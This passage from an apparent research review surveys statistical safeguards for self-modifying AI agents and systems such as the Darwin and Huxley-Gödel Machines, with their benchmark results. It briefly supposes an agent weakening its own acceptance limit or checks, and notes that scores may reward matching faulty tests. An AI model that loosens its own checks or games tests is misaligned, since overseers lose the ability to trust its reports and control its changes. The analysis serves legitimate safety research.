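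By their theorem, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most the total budget. The system must choose the candidate and the error rate before it sees the test data, and each test must be valid given everything that happened earlier. Failed tests use up the budget too. If the measure of performance also stays the same, then with at least 95 per cent probability every accepted change is a real improvement.

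Strict tests need more data, but not in proportion to their strictness. To detect an average improvement of two percentage points nine times out of ten, a formula from Wu and colleagues gives about 53,000 paired comparisons at an error rate of 5 per cent and 91,000 at 0.05 per cent. So a rate a hundred times lower needs less than twice as much data. (These numbers are sufficient for one simple test, and a better test may need fewer.)

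If the amount of data is fixed, a stricter test misses more improvements. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes, with small improvements and noisy measurements. They compared ordinary 5 per cent tests with a 5 per cent budget for the whole run.

| | 5% error rate per test | 5% budget for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that accepted a useless or harmful change | 3.95% | 0.15% |
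| Useful changes accepted per run | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Final utility | 0.121 | 0.031 |

The ordinary tests made few mistakes because a quick preliminary screen let only about four no-effect changes per run reach a test, and the tests were stricter in practice than their nominal error rate implied. Almost all the changes they wrongly accepted made no difference. An agent maximizing expected utility would therefore choose the ordinary tests here. The budget makes more sense when a single bad change could do lasting damage.

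Keeping any change that scores higher can be much riskier. In another simulation, a program that estimated the area under a curve adjusted how finely it divided the curve up. When it accepted any setting that did better on eight randomly chosen problems, 76.5 per cent of runs accepted a harmful change. None of the 2,000 runs with an error budget did. But the budget raised the final success rate only from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent and required about nine times as many evaluations. Ordinary 5 per cent tests also accepted no harmful changes, with slightly fewer evaluations than the budget.

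Wu and colleagues also tried the system on an image classifier. Lowering the learning rate raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on the images used to choose among candidates and by 11.9 points in a separate test, so the system accepted the new version. The next candidate was 0.43 points better on the first set of images but 0.02 points worse in the separate test, and the system rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to estimate how often it would make mistakes over a long series.

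The total budget may eventually stop all improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if every test uses at most a fixed number of yes-or-no observations, and the error rates follow a schedule like the one above, the system will accept only finitely many changes however long it runs. The result doesn't predict when the changes will stop. For tests with up to 512 observations, their bound on the expected number of accepted changes is 2^512 × 0.05.

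Relaxing the rule to "no worse than before, within a margin" can let small losses accumulate over many updates. Wu and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues, who called this problem bio-creep in a 2021 study of medical prediction software. If each new version may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten approved updates could leave the system ten points worse.

### When the set of possible designs keeps growing

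A self-improving agent can also widen the range of rules it is able to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when this removes the guarantee that the agent will learn from a limited amount of data.

Suppose an agent labels numbers between -1 and 1 "yes" or "no" according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves the fit to its data. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten different numbers, and one of degree 999 can fit any labels on a thousand, even if some of the labels are wrong. Once the degree is high enough to fit any labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will label new numbers correctly.

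The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of examples that a collection of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1.

Let G be the collection of all the rules that the agent could come to use under its policy for changing itself. Wang and colleagues prove that G is learnable if and only if

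VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

Here "learnable" means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough whatever the source of the data and whichever rule in G is best. The theorem requires examples drawn independently from one unchanging source. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the theorem doesn't account for computing time. Wang and colleagues analyse one part of the agent at a time, so if several parts can change together, G must include every rule that the combined changes could produce.

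Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent isn't enough. Suppose each version contains a single fixed rule, and so has a VC dimension of 0. If the agent can rewrite itself into any of infinitely many versions, their rules together may still have an infinite VC dimension.

Checking designs on separate validation data doesn't remove the problem if the agent can try enough of them. Suppose it tries 10,000 designs that guess at random and scores each on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The best one will typically get about 69 right, but it will get only about half of any new questions right.

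Wang and colleagues therefore propose two requirements for accepting a change. The improvement on the validation data must exceed a margin for chance error, and the new design must belong to a family whose VC dimension stays below a limit. The agent must fix the family and the limit before it looks at the validation data, and the limit can be higher if the agent has more training data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount. If that amount is one percentage point and the agent starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, it can accept at most 30 changes.

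The margin can be large, though Wang and colleagues give its size only up to a constant. If the constant is 1 and the confidence level is 95 per cent, an agent with a VC limit of 10 and 10,000 validation examples would reject any improvement smaller than about seven percentage points.

An agent that breaks the limit may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better on new data than worst-case bounds would suggest. The theorem also concerns how many examples are enough for every rule in the collection. The collection of all programs has an infinite VC dimension, but by the Occam bound, a short program that fits enough examples will very probably have a low error rate. An agent could therefore leave its set of designs unbounded and demand more evidence for more complicated ones, as long as it fixed the complexity penalty before seeing the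 data.

These statistical guarantees hold only if the agent does not change its acceptance rule. Wu and colleagues put the tests and the record of the error budget in a layer that no accepted change can alter. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent seeking higher utility may have a reason to weaken the limit on its designs, and that a second rule protecting that limit would need protection too. The Gödel machine may rewrite its proof searcher only after proving from its current axioms that the rewrite is worthwhile.

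## What self-improving systems built so far use

The self-improving systems that researchers have built in the last few years write a change to their own code, test it on programming problems, and use the scores to choose what to change next. They have no proofs like the Gödel machine's and no limit on their total mistakes.

### An archive of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read, write and run code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which such agents rewrite that program. The researchers kept the language model's weights fixed, so any improvement had to come from the code around it.

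The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or replace whole files, and then goes through 80 rounds. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) gives some details of these rounds from the system's public logs.

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. It usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of that failure, including the results of tests that the agent never saw, and proposes a general improvement. (In some rounds the system uses a goal written by its designers instead.)
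3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent with score s and c working children becomes the next parent with probability proportional to

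1 / [(1 + c) × (1 + e^(-10(s - 0.5)))]

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth gets 0.047. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05. These weights aren't posteriors, because they fall when an agent has children even if there is no new evidence about its quality, and they are the same for 5 successes in 10 tasks as for 100 in 200.

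Zhang and colleagues used a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real open-source software that human reviewers had filtered. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. It could now view files by line and replace a particular piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. One run took about two weeks, and the calls to language models cost a substantial amount.

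They also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made every edit, so that better agents never edited themselves, the best score was 39 per cent. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the best score was 23 per cent. The archive matters because some useful changes come after harmful ones. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. But each of these figures comes from a single run, so luck could explain some of the difference.

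### Judging agents by their descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that the best-scoring agents have the best descendants. On two benchmarks, the scores that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, SICA, had correlations of at most 0.44 with long-term improvement. Pooling the test results of an agent and all its descendants gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Their system therefore uses these pooled results to choose parents.

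The system represents uncertainty about a lineage's pass rate with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over rates from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) makes every pass rate equally probable. Each passed test adds 1 to the first number and each failed test adds 1 to the second.

Suppose we start from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and see 7 passes and 3 failures. If the pass rate is r, the likelihood of these results is proportional to r^7 × (1 - r)^3. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives Beta(8, 4), whose average is 8/12, or 0.67. If the next two tests are failures, the distribution becomes Beta(8, 6) and the average falls to 0.57.

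Now suppose agents X and Y each have two children, and every agent has taken ten tests.

| | Own passes | Passes in the whole lineage | Belief about the lineage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 of 10 | 12 of 30 | Beta(13, 19) | 0.41 |
| Y | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | Beta(19, 13) | 0.59 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be 2.7 times as likely to pick X as Y, because X itself scores higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling, which draws one pass rate at random from each agent's distribution and chooses the agent with the highest draw. Between X and Y, it picks Y about 94 per cent of the time. It still picks X occasionally, in case X's descendants have done badly only by chance.

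The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately when to test an agent and when to create a new one. It can switch to another agent between tests, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps testing a new agent until a stage is complete, even if the agent fails nine tasks in a row.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent the method found solved 34 (56.7 per cent), against 32 (53.3 per cent) and 30 (50 per cent) for the two earlier systems, and the search took less than half the computing time. Because the scores differ by only two to four tasks, the reduction in computing time is better evidence for the method than the scores are.

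Wang and colleagues prove that a system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew how good the best agent in each lineage would eventually be. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, and that proofs use no resources. A pooled pass rate gives a system much less information than that, and the proof doesn't show how well a system relying on such a rate will do.

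### How much of the bookkeeping is Bayesian

The Beta distribution is the exact posterior for a single agent's pass rate if the tests are independent draws from the same source and every pass rate was equally probable beforehand. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses this distribution at the end to return the agent whose pass rate is highest at some low percentile of the posterior, rather than the agent with the highest average. This penalizes agents that have taken few tests. For example, an agent that passes 9 of 10 tests has a slightly higher average than one that passes 50 of 60. But the 5th percentile is about 0.64 for the first agent and 0.74 for the second, so the system would return the second.

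The system is searching for the best descendant, but the distribution for a lineage pools the results of all its agents, so it is not the posterior for any quantity the search needs. Suppose a lineage has two agents, one that passes 90 per cent of its tests and one that passes 10 per cent, and each has taken 50 tests. The pooled record gives Beta(51, 51), which puts nearly all its probability on pass rates close to one half, though neither agent has such a rate. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing promising agents more often, which moves the pooled average towards the best members.

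The system also multiplies both Beta parameters by a factor that grows during the search, so that choices become less random as the budget runs out. A factor of four turns Beta(19, 13) into Beta(76, 52), which has the same average and about half the spread, as if the lineage had taken about 96 more tests.

Lai, Lai and Liu (2026), in *Beyond the Node*, use similar beliefs about lineages in a system that improves rules of thumb but doesn't change itself. A language model writes the rules for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. A rule that scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds 0.7 to the first number of the Beta distribution and 0.3 to the second. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, the distribution is for results that are either successes or failures. They could have recorded a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise, but each rule gets so few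 evaluations that they preferred to avoid the extra noise.

Other adjustments move the Beta parameters further from those of a posterior. A descendant's result counts for 20 per cent less towards an ancestor's estimate with each generation between them. The system also adds ten imaginary evaluations, divided in the same proportions as the current average. After one score of 0.7, this changes a new lineage's distribution from Beta(1.7, 1.3) to about Beta(7.4, 5.6), which treats one evaluation as if it were eleven. Halfway through the search, the system also doubles both parameters.

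These departures from Bayes' rule seem to help. When Lai and colleagues removed them one at a time on routes through 50 cities, results got 5.0 per cent worse without the discount on distant descendants, 6.7 per cent worse without the gradual shrinking of the spread, and 1.9 per cent worse without the imaginary evaluations. The figures are averages of only three runs, but they fit the earlier point that a searcher with a limited budget may do better by not updating exactly.

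### How blind are the edits?

Donald Campbell's theory of blind variation would describe these systems well if their edits were unrelated to the failures that prompted them. The edits clearly aren't blind in one respect, because a language model trained on a lot of code proposes sensible changes, whereas random changes to a program's characters would nearly always break it. That doesn't settle whether the model also learns anything from the particular failure it reads about.

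The logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine make it possible to test this, because the system chose the failure at random. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If the choice of failure had no effect on the edit, the chosen task has a one in ten chance of being among the 4. Rong He added up these chances for 145 edits and expected 16.4 of them to repair the chosen failure, but only 12 did. The edits repaired 8.3 per cent of the chosen failures and 11.6 per cent of the parents' other failures, a difference that chance could easily produce.

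If reading about a failure had raised the chance of repairing it by 8 percentage points, the test would have detected this about 89 per cent of the time, but it could have missed a smaller effect. The test also can't detect an edit that helps with every failure equally, and o1 was asked for general improvements. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. That change is useful, and each failure may have been a good reason to make it.

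The edits were also not much better than neutral on average. A typical edit let the agent solve about 7 tasks its parent had failed and made it fail about 6 its parent had solved. Rong He simulated the search using edits whose effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits. The highest score in a simulated run was typically 51 per cent, close to the real run's 50 per cent. So selection among changes that are as likely to hurt as to help could have produced the whole improvement, much as it does with mutations. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't rule out others.

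In controlled experiments, feedback sometimes directed the edits. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. Of 27 revisions, 14 repaired that question, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average score fell by 19 points, partly because many revisions changed a line about the length and format of answers.

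In a second experiment, the editor could not change the answer format, and the target question stayed fixed. The editor saw either the failure on that question or another failure of the same type. Seeing the target failure instead of the similar one raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B. The increase for Phi-4-mini, another small model, was 7 points and not statistically significant. In a third setting, an agent used a set of helper programs, some with planted bugs. A similar failure was as informative as the target in this setting because the same bug caused both.

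Fixing a particular failure didn't necessarily make an agent better at new questions. In the experiments with written instructions, almost all the gains on new questions came from agents that Rong He had given a bad rule, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. Removing one such rule corrects many answers at once. Without a planted rule, even eight rounds of revision brought no clear improvement on average.

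### Scoring edits before running them

Testing every edit takes a lot of compute, and a lineage's record has no results for untested edits. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) try to predict which edits are worth testing. They use a linear formula that predicts an edit's score from the parent's score and eight numbers computed from the edit's text. Each run first tests 96 edits to set the formula's coefficients. In each of the next 24 steps, a language model proposes eight edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

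They compared this with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents, giving both methods the same number of tests. The table shows average scores over twelve runs on problems that neither search had used.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel selection | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
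| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Predicting scores did at least as well in all four cases, but the evidence that it is better is weak. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from -0.9 to 4.7. The predictions were only weakly related to the edits' measured scores, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Setting the coefficients on HumanEval+ took 86 per cent of the tests, so the method breaks even only if each later choice is much better. The comparison counts tests but not the work of writing edits, and the predictive method involved writing more edits.

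Darzi and colleagues' formula gives one number for each edit and no measure of uncertainty, so it isn't a posterior. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts every new agent with a Beta(1, 1) prior, whatever the edit contains. The formula's prediction could set that prior instead, and the tests could then update it.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another way to get information early. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a reviewer agent judges the coding agent's work before the full evaluation, and the two agents evolve together. A second system, Group-Evolving Agents, combines changes from different lineages, as crossover does.

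The four main systems divide the work as follows.

| System | What proposes changes | What tests them | Is anything a posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o1 suggests a change and the parent writes it | Benchmark tasks, in stages | No |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The chosen agent edits its own code | Benchmark tasks, one at a time | Yes for one agent's pass rate, under the assumptions above, but not for a lineage |
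| Lai and colleagues | A language model alters or combines rules | The quality of the rules' solutions to sample problems | No, because of the adjustments |
| Darzi and colleagues | A language model writes edits and a formula picks one | Automatic checks of the code | No |

### What a higher benchmark score leaves open

When a search picks the best of many agents, that agent's score on the search tasks overstates its ability. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent of the whole benchmark. The starting agent solved 14.0 and 14.2 per cent. The gain was therefore more than a quarter smaller on the whole benchmark, even though it included the 50 search tasks.

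The rest of the gain is real, and some of it carries over to other tasks and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench had not used Polyglot in its search, but it scored 28.9 per cent there, about twice the starting agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent with the same model.

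The benchmark may be faulty. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using it to measure coding ability in February 2026. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 often-failed problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure can't easily explain why one agent does better than another when both use the same frozen model. But a score based on faulty tests partly measures how well an agent's solutions match what those tests accept, and o1 saw the test results when it proposed changes.

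The scores alone don't show how much of the difference between systems is due to the search, because the systems also use different language models. The later *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Darzi et al., 2026) reports that its system scored 78.3 per cent on the same 60 tasks as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. That system used Qwen3.6, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine used GPT-5 mini and the Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

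A benchmark also measures only what its tasks require. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark doesn't test safety or robustness, repeated self-modification could make an agent worse in those respects while its score rises. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

A rising score doesn't show that agents are getting better at improving themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on skill at coding and self-modification increasing together. Its procedure for writing the instructions for each change is fixed, but *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that agents can rewrite this procedure too. In the original logs, Rong He found no sign that better agents made better edits, and the average benefit of an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

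Self-editing did help in another way, by giving selection more working agents to choose from. When agents edited themselves, the share of attempts on SWE-bench that produced a working agent rose from 43 per cent in the first half of the run to 55 per cent in the second. When the original agent made all the edits, the share fell from 42 to 23 per cent, perhaps because the code it was editing had become less and less like its own. But even if every attempt had worked, there would have been only about 2.3 times as many working agents per attempt as in the first half of the self-editing run.
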